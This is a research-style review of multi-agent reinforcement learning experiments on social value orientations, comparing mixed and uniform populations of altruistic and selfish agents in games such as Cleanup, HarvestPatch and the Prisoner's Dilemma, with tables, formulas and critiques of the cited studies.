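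In Cleanup, a 20° larger angle was associated with about 34 more units of pollution removed per episode. This is better evidence of a contribution than the abstention score because an idle agent can't remove pollution. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of angles. In their Clean Up, selfish agents cleaned about 9 river tiles and agents at 90° cleaned about 99.

Agents with higher angles also left for the river with more apples still in view, about half an apple more for each twenty degrees. The effect was the same size after McKee and colleagues accounted for how often each agent made the trip. An agent that waits for the orchard to empty has let pollution build up too far, and no agent earns any reward until the river recovers. Willis and colleagues found that three of seven agents trained without reward sharing waited this way. They cleaned at the start, left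 the river when apples appeared, and went back only after the apples had run out. After training with sharing, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples.

The agents nevertheless behaved more selfishly than intended, with observed reward angles below their targets in both games. Since the coefficients are greater than 1, the shortfall was largest among the less altruistic agents and narrowed as the target rose. Part of the shortfall follows from the formula, which leaves the agent's own reward intact and adds only a limited penalty. But no formula could remove all of it, because whoever earns the most in a group earns at least as much as the average of the others. If rewards are positive, that agent's observed angle is therefore 45° or less. In a population where nearly every target is above 60°, at least one agent in every group of five has to miss by 15° or more.

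These results show that the angle affects particular, recognisable behaviours among agents that already give one another's rewards a lot of weight. McKee and colleagues assigned the angles before training, so the behaviour cannot have caused the angle. However, they studied only one population of 30 agents per game, and they chose both populations from those that had earned high returns. A population whose altruistic agents found nothing useful to do would have been less likely to qualify. Most of the angles lay between 60° and 90°, so the regressions compare strong altruists with slightly weaker ones and can't show how a selfish agent would behave in the same population.

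### The missing competitors

McKee and colleagues used only angles from 0° to 90°, which excludes competitive ones. They chose this range because it matches earlier work on reward sharing, but noted that there are interesting preferences elsewhere on the ring. Madhushani and colleagues used one mildly competitive angle, −15°. An agent at that angle would give up a point of its own only if doing so took more than 3.7 points from its partner.

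In the one-shot games, an agent at −15° faces the same kind of problem as a selfish agent: it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, does the opposite of its partner in Chicken and matches its partner in Stag Hunt. The only difference is how confident it must be about what its partner will do. Below about −22°, defection becomes the best action in Chicken whatever the partner does. Below about −27°, the same happens in Stag Hunt, which then loses its cooperative equilibrium. Neither study trained an agent anywhere near −45°, the angle of a pure competitor, who cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

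The target-angle formula could not easily represent such an agent. As long as everyone's rewards are positive, the observed angle is between 0° and 90°, so lowering the target from 0° to −15° adds a constant to the penalty and leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. To reach a negative angle, the agent would have to push the others' rewards below zero, which in HarvestPatch and Cleanup means using the beam.

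A weighted-sum competitor would have an even more direct reason to fire. In the versions of those games that McKee and colleagues used, the shooter loses one point for each hit but lowers the average reward of the other four players by 12.5 points. At −15°, each hit gives the shooter a net weighted reward of about 2.3 points, before any retaliation, and any angle below about −5° produces a net gain. The selfish agents in that study fired often at the start of training but soon learned to stop. A slightly competitive agent would have had a reason to continue, and neither experiment tested how that would affect the altruists around it.

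## Do mixed populations earn more than uniform ones?

In the main experiment on this question, mixed populations earned the most in one game and uniform altruists earned the most in the other. McKee and colleagues trained 92 populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and another 92 in Cleanup. In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. The other 80 were mixed, with four populations for each combination of five mean angles and four standard deviations, which ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°. All the agents learned under the target-angle reward, with the same penalty weight for every population in a game.

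The table shows what each kind of population earned once learning had levelled off, with standard deviations in brackets. Collective return is the sum of the agents' rewards from the game, excluding the penalty. The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | Mean angle | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
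|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
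| Mixed | 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned a third more than the 75° mixtures in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup the 75° mixtures earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. Mixing made no practical difference in Cleanup at means of 45° or below, where every kind of population earned almost nothing. Equality scores in those rows mean little because the Gini coefficient becomes unstable when total reward is close to zero. At 60°, the standard deviation of reward in Cleanup is larger than the mean reward, so some populations probably learned to keep the river clean while others did not.

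The returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, since dividing them by 30 gives averages close to the medians that McKee and colleagues report separately. If so, agents in a 75° mixture earned an average of about 65 apples per episode in Cleanup, compared with about 19 for agents in a uniform altruistic population.

### Why uniform altruists split into givers and takers

The uniform altruists' high total reward in HarvestPatch went to a minority of them. If some of the 30 agents shared all the reward equally and the rest got nothing, the equality score would be the fraction of agents that earned anything. A score of 0.29 would then mean about nine earners, and the 0.41 in Cleanup would mean about twelve. The real distributions presumably did not fit this pattern exactly.

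McKee and colleagues had not expected this. Their explanation is that the altruists cannot all get what they want. Each agent at 90° wants the others to earn apples and to earn none itself, but if no agent picks apples, none of them earns any reward. Most of the agents appear to have settled into supporting the group, while a smaller number specialised in collecting what the group produced, against their own preferences. McKee and colleagues inferred this from how the rewards were distributed, and they measured individual behaviour only in mixed populations.

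The shape of the target-angle reward may help to explain why agents ended up at the extremes. For an altruist, as long as rewards are positive, the formula simplifies to

$$U_i = r_i - w\arctan\frac{r_i}{\bar{r}_{-i}}.$$

The arctangent rises steeply at first and then flattens. If the others' average reward is 1, a small increase in the agent's own reward raises the penalty ten times as much when that reward is 0 as when it is 3. Starting to eat therefore adds the most to the penalty of an agent with no apples, while eating more adds little to the penalty of an agent that already eats far more than the others. Both eating and not eating reinforce themselves, so small accidental differences can lead identical learners to behave increasingly differently.

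An agent with a slightly lower target has much less incentive to give up apples altogether. With a target of 75°, it can still eat apples and be exactly on target, as long as the others earn about 3.7 times as much as it does. If it eats none, it misses its target by 15°.

Pairs of identical agents also split into different roles, even under different reward schemes. Wei and colleagues trained pairs in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They classed an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode and as a free rider otherwise. When both agents received the average of the two rewards, all ten runs ended with one cleaner and one free rider, and the equality score was 0.06. In separate runs, contributions to cleaning rose as the agents were made more altruistic, but when they were almost entirely altruistic, both rewards and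 work became much less equal.

Fixed roles cause another problem when groups keep changing. If only nine agents in a population of 30 ever eat apples, a random group of five contains none of them about 14% of the time, and its orchard goes unharvested. Fixed roles may do less harm in HarvestPatch than in Cleanup. The main danger in HarvestPatch is that too many agents eat too fast, which a group with one or two eaters and several abstainers avoids. In Cleanup, the abstainers also have to do the cleaning.

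### What the median agent earned

Because a high total can hide this inequality, McKee and colleagues used median return, the amount the middle agent in a population earns. They compared all 12 uniform populations with all 80 mixed ones using Welch's t-test, which does not assume the two groups have equal variance.

| Game | Median return, uniform | Median return, mixed | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
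| HarvestPatch | 15.8 | 27.8 | t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001 |
| Cleanup | 4.2 | 14.4 | t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020 |

Mixed populations did better on this measure in both games. But the median depends heavily on how many agents earn very little. If more than half earn nothing, the median is zero however much the others earn. McKee and colleagues also say they chose the measure after finding the inequality among the altruists, so the test is better treated as a follow-up to that finding than as a prediction that could have failed.

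The published averages allow a rough estimate of the altruists' median. In HarvestPatch, the uniform populations at 0° and 45° averaged about 20 and 22 apples per agent and shared them almost equally, so their medians must have been close to those means. The medians of the three kinds of uniform population averaged 15.8, so the altruists' median must have been about 6, although their mean was 52. In Cleanup, the other two kinds earned almost nothing, so the altruists' median must have been about 13.

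The 75° mixtures averaged about 39 apples per agent in HarvestPatch and 65 in Cleanup, and shared them fairly equally, so their medians were probably well above the pure altruists' in both games. This advantage is large enough to matter and does not depend on pooling the populations, but it's less clear that mixing caused it.

### The missing uniform population at 75°

McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°. Their 75° mixtures have varied angles and a lower average angle than the uniform altruists, and either difference could have produced the better results. An agent that aims for 75° has less reason to give up its own reward than one that aims for 90°, whether or not its partners have the same target.

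The pooled test does not solve this problem, even though the average angle is 45° in both sets of populations. The uniform set contains only populations at 0°, 45° and 90°, whereas the mixed set has means from 15° to 75°. Returns do not rise evenly with the angle. In Cleanup, nearly all the reward earned by mixed populations came from those with means of 60° and 75°, and the uniform set has no populations at those angles. If the best angle for any population lies between 60° and 80°, the mixed set would earn more even if variety had no effect.

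Mixed and uniform populations share only one mean orientation, 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations earned 764.1 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 665.9, but returns varied so much between populations that chance could easily explain the gap (p ≈ 0.15 in a Welch's test on the published figures). In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned 6.3 and the uniform ones 1.1. The same test gives p ≈ 0.02, but the difference is only a sixth of an apple per agent. Equality was slightly lower in the mixed populations in both games.

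Another rough check is to draw straight lines between the returns of the uniform populations and compare them with the mixtures' returns. In HarvestPatch, the line gives 1,257 at 75°, slightly more than the mixtures' 1,168, and it is also higher than their return at 60°, so this check shows no sign that mixing raised the total. In Cleanup, the line gives only 376 at 75°, about a fifth of what the mixtures earned. Either variety helped a great deal in Cleanup, or uniform populations would also have done best at an angle below 90°.

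The second possibility is realistic, since uniform groups with a target of 67.5° did well in Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up. However, those scores are not comparable with those of McKee and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues trained no mixed groups, so their results do not show whether variety would have helped. The later experiments by Madhushani and colleagues do not show this either, because their comparison agents were selfish.

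McKee and colleagues had tuned the penalty weight to maximise the collective return of altruists. This gave uniform altruists an advantage on that measure, which makes the mixtures' lead in Cleanup more striking. But the tuning didn't take equality into account, and a different weight might have led the altruists to share more evenly.

Mixed populations with the same mean had different standard deviations, which allows a more direct test of the effect of variety. McKee and colleagues regressed median return on the mean, the standard deviation and the interaction between them. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with slightly higher median returns when the mean was high (interaction coefficient 0.025, p = 0.030). In Cleanup, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). A standard correction for testing two games would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the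 HarvestPatch result would narrowly miss it.

This is a weak test because the range of spreads was narrow. At a mean of 75°, the widest spread would put about three of the 30 agents below 60°, and the narrowest would usually put none there. A few less altruistic agents that are willing to eat could plausibly keep the others from having to split into givers and takers, which would fit the result in HarvestPatch. But spread had no clear effect in Cleanup, where the mixtures had their largest lead. If variety were the main reason for that lead, more of it would probably have helped, unless the narrowest spread was already enough.

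### Groups in which only some agents dislike inequality

An earlier experiment varied how many members of a group had a social preference at all. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five in Cleanup and in Harvest, the predecessor of HarvestPatch. Some agents were selfish, and the others had one of two kinds of aversion to inequality. The general form of their reward is

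$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $e$ is an agent's smoothed reward. The term with $\alpha$ penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the term with $\beta$ penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so an envious agent that is one point behind a single partner loses 1.25 at every step, and a guilty agent that is one point ahead loses 0.0125.

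Guilt worked well in Cleanup, but only when a large share of the group had it. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high collective return. With fewer guilty agents, selfish agents could exploit them. In Harvest, even five guilty agents brought only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a clear signal in Cleanup, where an agent earning more than the others can close the gap by cleaning, but a noisy one in Harvest, where the gap depends on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples.

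They also give a simplified account of why guilt needs numbers. Suppose that in the short run, a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns a smaller amount $c$. If $x$ of $N$ agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by $(d-c)x/N$. With guilt of strength $g$, defecting is then worth

$$d - g\,(d-c)\frac{x}{N},$$

which is less than $c$ once $x/N$ exceeds $1/g$. When almost everyone defects, a defector has hardly anyone to feel guilty towards, so guilt cannot get cooperation started. Once enough agents cooperate, it can keep cooperation going.

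Envy had the opposite pattern, helping in Harvest but not in Cleanup. In Harvest, a single envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it used the punishment beam. An envious agent that is two points behind one partner loses 2.5 points per step, so a successful shot immediately makes up for the point lost by firing. The other agents then learned to avoid fines by taking fewer apples. In Cleanup, a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

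Hughes and colleagues describe huge losses to the fines used for policing in Harvest, so the group picked far more apples than its collective return would suggest. A mixed group can therefore prevent overharvesting and still lose much of what it gains.

Both preferences also gave agents immediate feedback about consequences that would otherwise appear much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. Social preferences help in these games partly by making a long-term problem easier to learn.

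These results show that the right mixture depends on both the preference and the game. Like the later experiment, however, they do not separate the effect of variety from that of the preference's average strength. Adding an envious agent to a selfish group makes the group both more varied and more envious on average. A fair comparison would be a group of five agents, each a fifth as envious as that one, but Hughes and colleagues report no results for such a group.

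### When a group needs different roles

A team can benefit from its members doing different things even if they all have the same goal. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out when this is true for teams that share one reward. In its model, each agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several tasks. One function turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can get when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

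Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If the agents specialise in different tasks, both tasks score 1 and the team's reward is 1. If both agents split their effort evenly, the reward is 0.5, so the gain from diversity is 0.5. If each task's score is instead the average effort, the reward is 0.5 either way, so the gain is zero.

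Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this. Diverse teams earn more than uniform ones when concentrating effort raises a task's score, so that one agent's full effort is worth more than two half-efforts, unless the best uniform plan is to put everyone on the same task. If spreading effort evenly raises the score, diversity never helps. Under further assumptions, it also doesn't help if the team is rewarded for doing very well on one task and neglecting the others. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, learning agents' gains from diversity matched the predictions. In simulated navigation, tag and football, the theory still predicted which rewards would favour diversity.

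By this reasoning, Cleanup should favour specialists more than HarvestPatch does. In Cleanup, the group must both clean the river and pick apples, and an agent that does both jobs wastes steps walking between them. In HarvestPatch, all agents have the same job of harvesting with restraint. This fits the finding that mixed populations had their advantage in Cleanup. The argument is only an analogy, though, because the theory assumes a shared reward and leaves out the conflict between private and group interest.

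The theory also concerns differences in behaviour, which don't require different preferences. Amir and colleagues found that the measured gain vanished when agents with identical networks could observe one another well enough, because they could then take different roles anyway. The uniform altruists in McKee and colleagues' study had evidently specialised too, but they earned much less in Cleanup than the 75° mixtures. In those mixtures, agents with higher angles cleaned more, and rewards were nearly equal. Specialisation is not enough if too few specialists do the work the group needs, or if random grouping puts the wrong ones together.

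In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) could choose the number of roles, $k$. Each agent learns what fraction of its reward to give every other agent, rather than having a fixed angle, and what it receives from the others defines its role. Training penalises a group whose sharing patterns do not fit $k$ roles.

Li and colleagues tested several values of $k$, the number of roles, ten times each in a large version of Cleanup with ten agents. With one role, the agents learned similar sharing patterns and the group did poorly. It did well with two roles, as one would expect in a game of cleaning and picking, and also with three or four. Some of the additional roles were close copies of each other, which would explain why they did no harm. With nine roles, the sharing patterns became close to random, some agents did nothing useful, and performance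 fell again.

These results suggest that variety helps a group up to the number of distinct jobs in its task, and that more variety can hurt. McKee and colleagues treat fixed roles as a failure to learn a general policy, but Li and colleagues treat them as the solution. Li and colleagues' agents earned about twice as much as agents trained with a rival method in which roles kept changing. The disagreement comes partly from the set-up, since fixed roles are less risky when the same ten agents always play together than when five partners are drawn at random from 30. Li and colleagues also judged success by average reward, and they acknowledge that a fixed division of labour may be unfair to the agents that earn less.

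Role differences can also emerge among selfish agents. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) gave self-interested learners a model of social norms, in which the agents' sanctions shift reward from antisocial roles to useful ones that otherwise bring little reward. The group then learned a productive division of labour that filled all the critical roles. A mixture of orientations is therefore one of several ways to fill the necessary roles.

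Inequality among altruists can also be reduced without mixing orientations. Wei and colleagues gave both agents in a pair the same combination of altruism and concern for fairness. In the harder version of Cleanup, nine of ten runs ended with both agents cleaning. These pairs had an equality score of 0.77 and a collective return per step of 0.31, compared with 0.06 and 0.18 for pairs that simply shared their reward. The two kinds of pairs did about the same amount of cleaning, but they got more apples when both agents took part.

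The remedy was less reliable when the cleaning beam always worked. Six of ten runs produced two cleaners, and the other four produced one cleaner and one free rider. Wei and colleagues trained only pairs in Cleanup and left mixed populations for future work, so their experiments can't show whether variety would improve on fairness or just replace it. They do show that agents with uniform preferences can avoid the unequal outcome seen among the 90° agents. Comparing mixed populations with fair-minded altruists would therefore be a stricter test than the comparisons with pure altruists made so far.

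The difference between cleaning games and harvesting games also appears in a recent test with large language models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) compares uniform teams, in which one model controls all five players, with a mixed team of five different models. In the cleaning game, the mixed team collected more apples than every uniform team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. In the orchard game, the mixed team used up the apples as quickly as most of the uniform teams, and far sooner than the uniform Claude team.

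These models differ in ability as well as in how they treat others, and none was assigned an orientation. The comparison has the same weakness as the older one, because the mixed team includes the model whose own team did best. One good cleaner can supply a whole group with apples, but one restrained harvester cannot stop four others from emptying an orchard. This difference could explain the results in both games even if variety itself has no benefit.

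### Differences in learning speed

Varied learning rates alone can turn a population of selfish learners from defection to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. A player who cooperates loses $c = 0.5$, and its partner gains $b = 1$. Each agent cooperates with probability $p$ (its reciprocity) after its partner has cooperated, and with probability $q$ (its forgiveness) after its partner has defected. At each learning step, every agent moves $p$ and $q$ in the direction that most increases its own payoff, and its learning rate determines how far.

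When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs were then close to 0.5, nearly the highest the group could achieve. No agent gave any weight to another agent's payoff in either case.

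The explanation begins with the condition under which cooperating is worth its cost to a selfish agent. A partner's responsiveness is $p - q$, the amount by which cooperation makes the partner more likely to cooperate in return. One more act of cooperation costs $c$ and brings back $b(p-q)$, so it pays when

$$p - q > \frac{c}{b},$$

which is 0.5 here. At the start, strategies are random and the average partner responds too little, so all agents become less forgiving. Fast learners also lose most of their reciprocity on the way. By the time slow learners have become unforgiving, those that began with high reciprocity still have much of it. They are now highly responsive partners, and if there are enough of them, it pays the rest of the population to cooperate again. With equal learning rates, too few agents keep enough reciprocity for this to happen.

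To confirm that the early period is decisive, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the agents' rates at the point where forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still went on to cooperate after all its agents were given the same sufficiently low rate, while one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after its agents were given varied ones. The varied rates had helped by preserving reciprocal strategies during the decline.

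A population with mixed orientations could contain this kind of variety without anyone intending it. An agent's orientation changes the size of its rewards and how much they fluctuate, which affects how much its network's weights change at each update. Agents with different orientations may therefore learn at different speeds even if they all have the same nominal learning rate. McKee and colleagues did not report how quickly individual agents learned, so we can't tell from their results whether such differences contributed to the mixtures' returns.

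It may not explain much, though. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, adding a little random noise to learning also led a large population with equal learning rates close to generous tit-for-tat. Neural networks that learn from randomly chosen groups already have plenty of noise, in uniform populations as well as mixed ones. The model's results also depended on population size. With 1,000 agents, the payoffs and the variety of learning rates nearly always determined the outcome, but with only ten, populations with the same settings often ended differently. McKee and colleagues' populations had 30 agents each, which is closer to the small case, and their orchard games have no simple equivalent of copying a partner's last move.

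An experiment could separate these explanations by training three kinds of population with a mean orientation of 75°: uniform with equal learning rates, uniform with varied learning rates, and mixed. If both kinds of uniform population matched the mixed populations' median return in Cleanup, the lower angle would be enough to explain the advantage over pure altruists. If only those with varied learning rates matched it, differences in learning speed would be the better explanation. If the mixed populations earned more than both, variety in orientation would be the best-supported explanation.

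## Does training among mixed partners help an agent deal with strangers?

Training against partners with mixed orientations has so far helped an agent deal with strangers in only one game out of four, and only slightly. In their third experiment, Madhushani and colleagues trained selfish agents against frozen partners and then tested them in Melting Pot. Agents trained with mixed partners scored best in Stag Hunt, but those trained with selfish partners scored better in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Externality Mushrooms. An earlier experiment, in which agents' preferences changed from episode to episode, produced agents that reciprocate both cooperation and defection.

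### What an agent could learn from varied partners

An agent trained only with selfish partners may never have seen anyone cooperate for long. When it meets a steady cooperator, it may play badly simply because its observations are unlike any it learned from. Training with many kinds of partner makes such unfamiliar situations rarer.

Variety can also teach an agent to treat partners differently. The agents in these experiments have a recurrent network layer, which carries information from one step to the next, so they can respond to how a partner has behaved. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose half of all partners always cooperate and the other half always defect. With the Melting Pot payoffs, an agent earns on average:

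| Game | Always cooperating | Always defecting | Best reply to each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Telling the partners apart gains an agent one point per interaction in Chicken and Stag Hunt, but nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to both partners.

One way to produce varied partners, used in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), is to add a random bonus to each agent's reward during training so that the agents develop different habits. Mixed orientations are a more structured version of this idea, because the agents differ only in how they weigh one another's rewards.

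### A selfish learner among frozen partners

The frozen partners were the mixed populations described earlier, with four agents in each matrix game and five in Externality Mushrooms. Madhushani and colleagues trained the best-response agent against them for a billion frames, drawing its partners at random in each episode. They trained another best-response agent the same way against an equal number of selfish partners.

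Some of their agents also trained by fictitious co-play, which adds partners of different skill. The usual method is to train several pairs of agents from different random starting points and save copies from the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then trains with all the copies. Madhushani and colleagues applied this method to their existing populations, using each partner's first version, its last version and the version that first earned half the partner's final reward.

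The matrix game tests used ten scenarios with unfamiliar partners, six of which included partners that retaliate in some way. Externality Mushrooms had four scenarios. In two, the agent joined either four cooperators or four defectors. In the other two, two identical copies of the agent joined either three cooperators or three defectors.

Madhushani and colleagues added two reference points. The first, an exploiter, is trained directly on the test scenario, so it shows roughly how well an agent could do if it already knew the strangers. The second, a random agent, shows what an agent earns without any skill. They also tested the selfish agents themselves, without any best-response training.

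In each scenario, the agent with the highest return scores 1, the one with the lowest scores 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their returns. The table gives each agent's average score over all scenarios in each game.

| Agent | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against mixed partners | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
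| Mixed partners, fictitious co-play | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Trained against selfish partners | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Selfish partners, fictitious co-play | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Selfish agent, no best-response training | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Exploiter | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

In Stag Hunt, the agent trained against mixed partners led the one trained against selfish partners by 0.020. A lead of 0.2 in just one of the ten scenarios would be enough to produce this difference. The scores come from three training runs and the table has no error bars, so both this lead and the small differences in the other direction could easily be due to chance.

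In the other three games, the agent trained against mixed partners did worse than a selfish agent with no best-response training. It scored about 0.73 on average over the four games, compared with 0.75 for the agent trained against selfish partners and 0.80 for the one that combined selfish partners with fictitious co-play. As Madhushani and colleagues note, at least one kind of best-response agent beat the plain selfish agent in every game. But the kind that did so changed from game to game, so someone choosing a training method in advance would not know which to pick.

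### Agents that adapted to their partners

The scores give little information about what the agents learned, so Madhushani and colleagues also recorded how often each agent cooperated with each test partner. They counted an interaction as cooperative if the agent was carrying more green resources than red.

In Stag Hunt, the agent trained against selfish partners always defected, because all its training partners had done the same. The agent trained against mixed partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which is the best reply to each. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that an agent can learn something useful from mixed partners.

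Adapting to the partner had only a small advantage over always defecting, partly because inventories are rarely pure. A partner carrying four green resources and one red cooperates with weight 0.8. An agent carrying the same mixture earns 2.96 points from the interaction, and an agent carrying one green and four red earns 2.24. An agent that always defects therefore loses about a quarter of the available reward, whereas it would lose half if both players used pure strategies. Against partners that defect, adapting has no advantage over always defecting.

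The agent trained against mixed partners also occasionally cooperated with defectors. Madhushani and colleagues argue that this did no harm because cooperating and defecting earn the same against a defector in Stag Hunt. But in their payoff matrix, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting earns 2, so the occasional cooperation probably lowered the agent's score.

In Chicken, the agent trained against mixed partners learned a different rule. It tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is again the best reply to each. The agent trained against selfish partners also sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, but without regard to its partner. That agent still scored higher, 0.745 against 0.696.

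Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the choice of test partners, most of which defected often. All the agents did about equally well against constant defectors. Agents trained against selfish partners did better against partners that cooperated about 40% of the time. There were too few constant cooperators for the adaptive agents to make up the difference.

Retaliation may also have contributed. Over ten interactions with a partner that defects permanently once the agent has defected, an agent that defects first and then cooperates earns 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 points, while one that always cooperates earns 30. The rule that the agent learned from fixed partners therefore loses points here. It works better against tit-for-tat, where alternating between the two actions earns 3.5 points per interaction.

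### Why it failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every best-response agent defected against every test partner. Their training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so the agents had no reason to tell one kind from the other.

This policy fails against partners that respond to the agent's actions. The table gives the points an agent would earn over ten interactions if both players used pure strategies.

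| Test partner | Always defecting | Always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 |
| Defects for good after one defection | 14 | 30 |
| Defects for good after two defections | 18 | 30 |
| Cooperates three times, then defects | 22 | 9 |

One partner defects until the agent retaliates, and then plays tit-for-tat. Against this partner, a constant defector scores 10 points and a constant cooperator scores none. An agent that defects once and then cooperates takes one more loss before the partner responds, but ends up with 25 points. An agent would discover this only by training with partners whose behaviour it can influence.

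Adding more orientations to the population might not provide partners who reciprocate. In a single round, no orientation between 0° and 90° makes it best to match a partner's move, whether cooperation or defection, and between about 14° and 34° it is best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Reciprocity could still develop over repeated rounds, but the agents would have to learn it themselves.

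This argument does not explain why the agents trained against selfish partners scored higher (0.777 and 0.783) than those trained against mixed partners (0.738 and 0.702). If all the agents defected against everyone, they should have earned about the same. Madhushani and colleagues found the gap surprising and left it for future work. The agents may have differed in how many red resources they collected or how quickly they found their partners, or the gap may be due to chance.

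### Partners with different levels of skill

In Externality Mushrooms, adding early versions of the partners raised the score from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish partners and from 0.619 to 0.764 with mixed ones. These increases are much larger than any change from mixing orientations. Madhushani and colleagues conclude that training with less proficient partners as well as proficient ones helps.

Early versions lowered the score in five of six comparisons in the matrix games. One possible reason for the difference from the mushroom game is that a beginner there still changes the supply of food for everyone, so the agent must learn to handle different mixtures of mushrooms. In a matrix game, a beginner that has collected few resources has a nearly even mixture of them, so the agent learns little from it about committed cooperators or defectors.

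The mushroom tests posed another difficulty because, in two of the four scenarios, the agent played alongside a copy of itself. It had never done this during best-response training, where it was the only learner among frozen partners. The plain selfish agents, however, had played half their training episodes with copies of themselves.

### When preferences change from episode to episode

Reciprocity does emerge in a different kind of training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, redrew the agents' preferences at the start of every episode and gave them only noisy information about the result. For each episode, a random draw divides the agents into groups that share rewards. Agent $i$ then learns from

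$$\tilde{r}_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$'s reward. Within a group, Baker draws the weights at random and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to one. Agents outside the group get no weight. Each agent sees the weights with random errors added, along with a measure of how large the errors may be. The size of the errors varies independently between agents, so one may know much more than another.

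A simplified calculation shows why this could lead an agent to copy its partner. In Baker's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. With two players, rewards are separate in half the episodes. In the other half they are shared, and each player on average gives equal weight to its own payoff and its partner's. Cooperating then changes an agent's reward by −2 if rewards are separate and by an average of $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$ if they are shared.

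An agent that knows nothing about the current episode expects to lose 0.5 by cooperating, so it should defect. Now suppose that its partner knows the weights and acts on them. If the partner cooperates, rewards must be shared, and the agent expects to gain 1 by cooperating too. If the partner defects, rewards are probably separate, and the agent expects to lose 1.4. Copying the partner is then the best policy even in a single exchange. (The calculation assumes independent weights. A partner that shares rewards still defects a quarter of the time, when its weight on the agent's reward is below one third.)

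Baker tested the agents with no shared rewards and no uncertainty, so they had the information to tell that they were playing the ordinary game. Each test lasted ten rounds, and the results are averages over ten training runs. Agents trained on their own reward alone defected against each other. Agents trained with random, uncertain preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

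The simplified calculation cannot fully explain this, because the agents in the test had information that their rewards were separate. They probably kept the habit of returning cooperation because it increased their own reward. Over ten rounds, the average length of a training episode, continuous cooperation earns 20 points, whereas defecting against a partner that retaliates permanently earns 4 points and then nothing.

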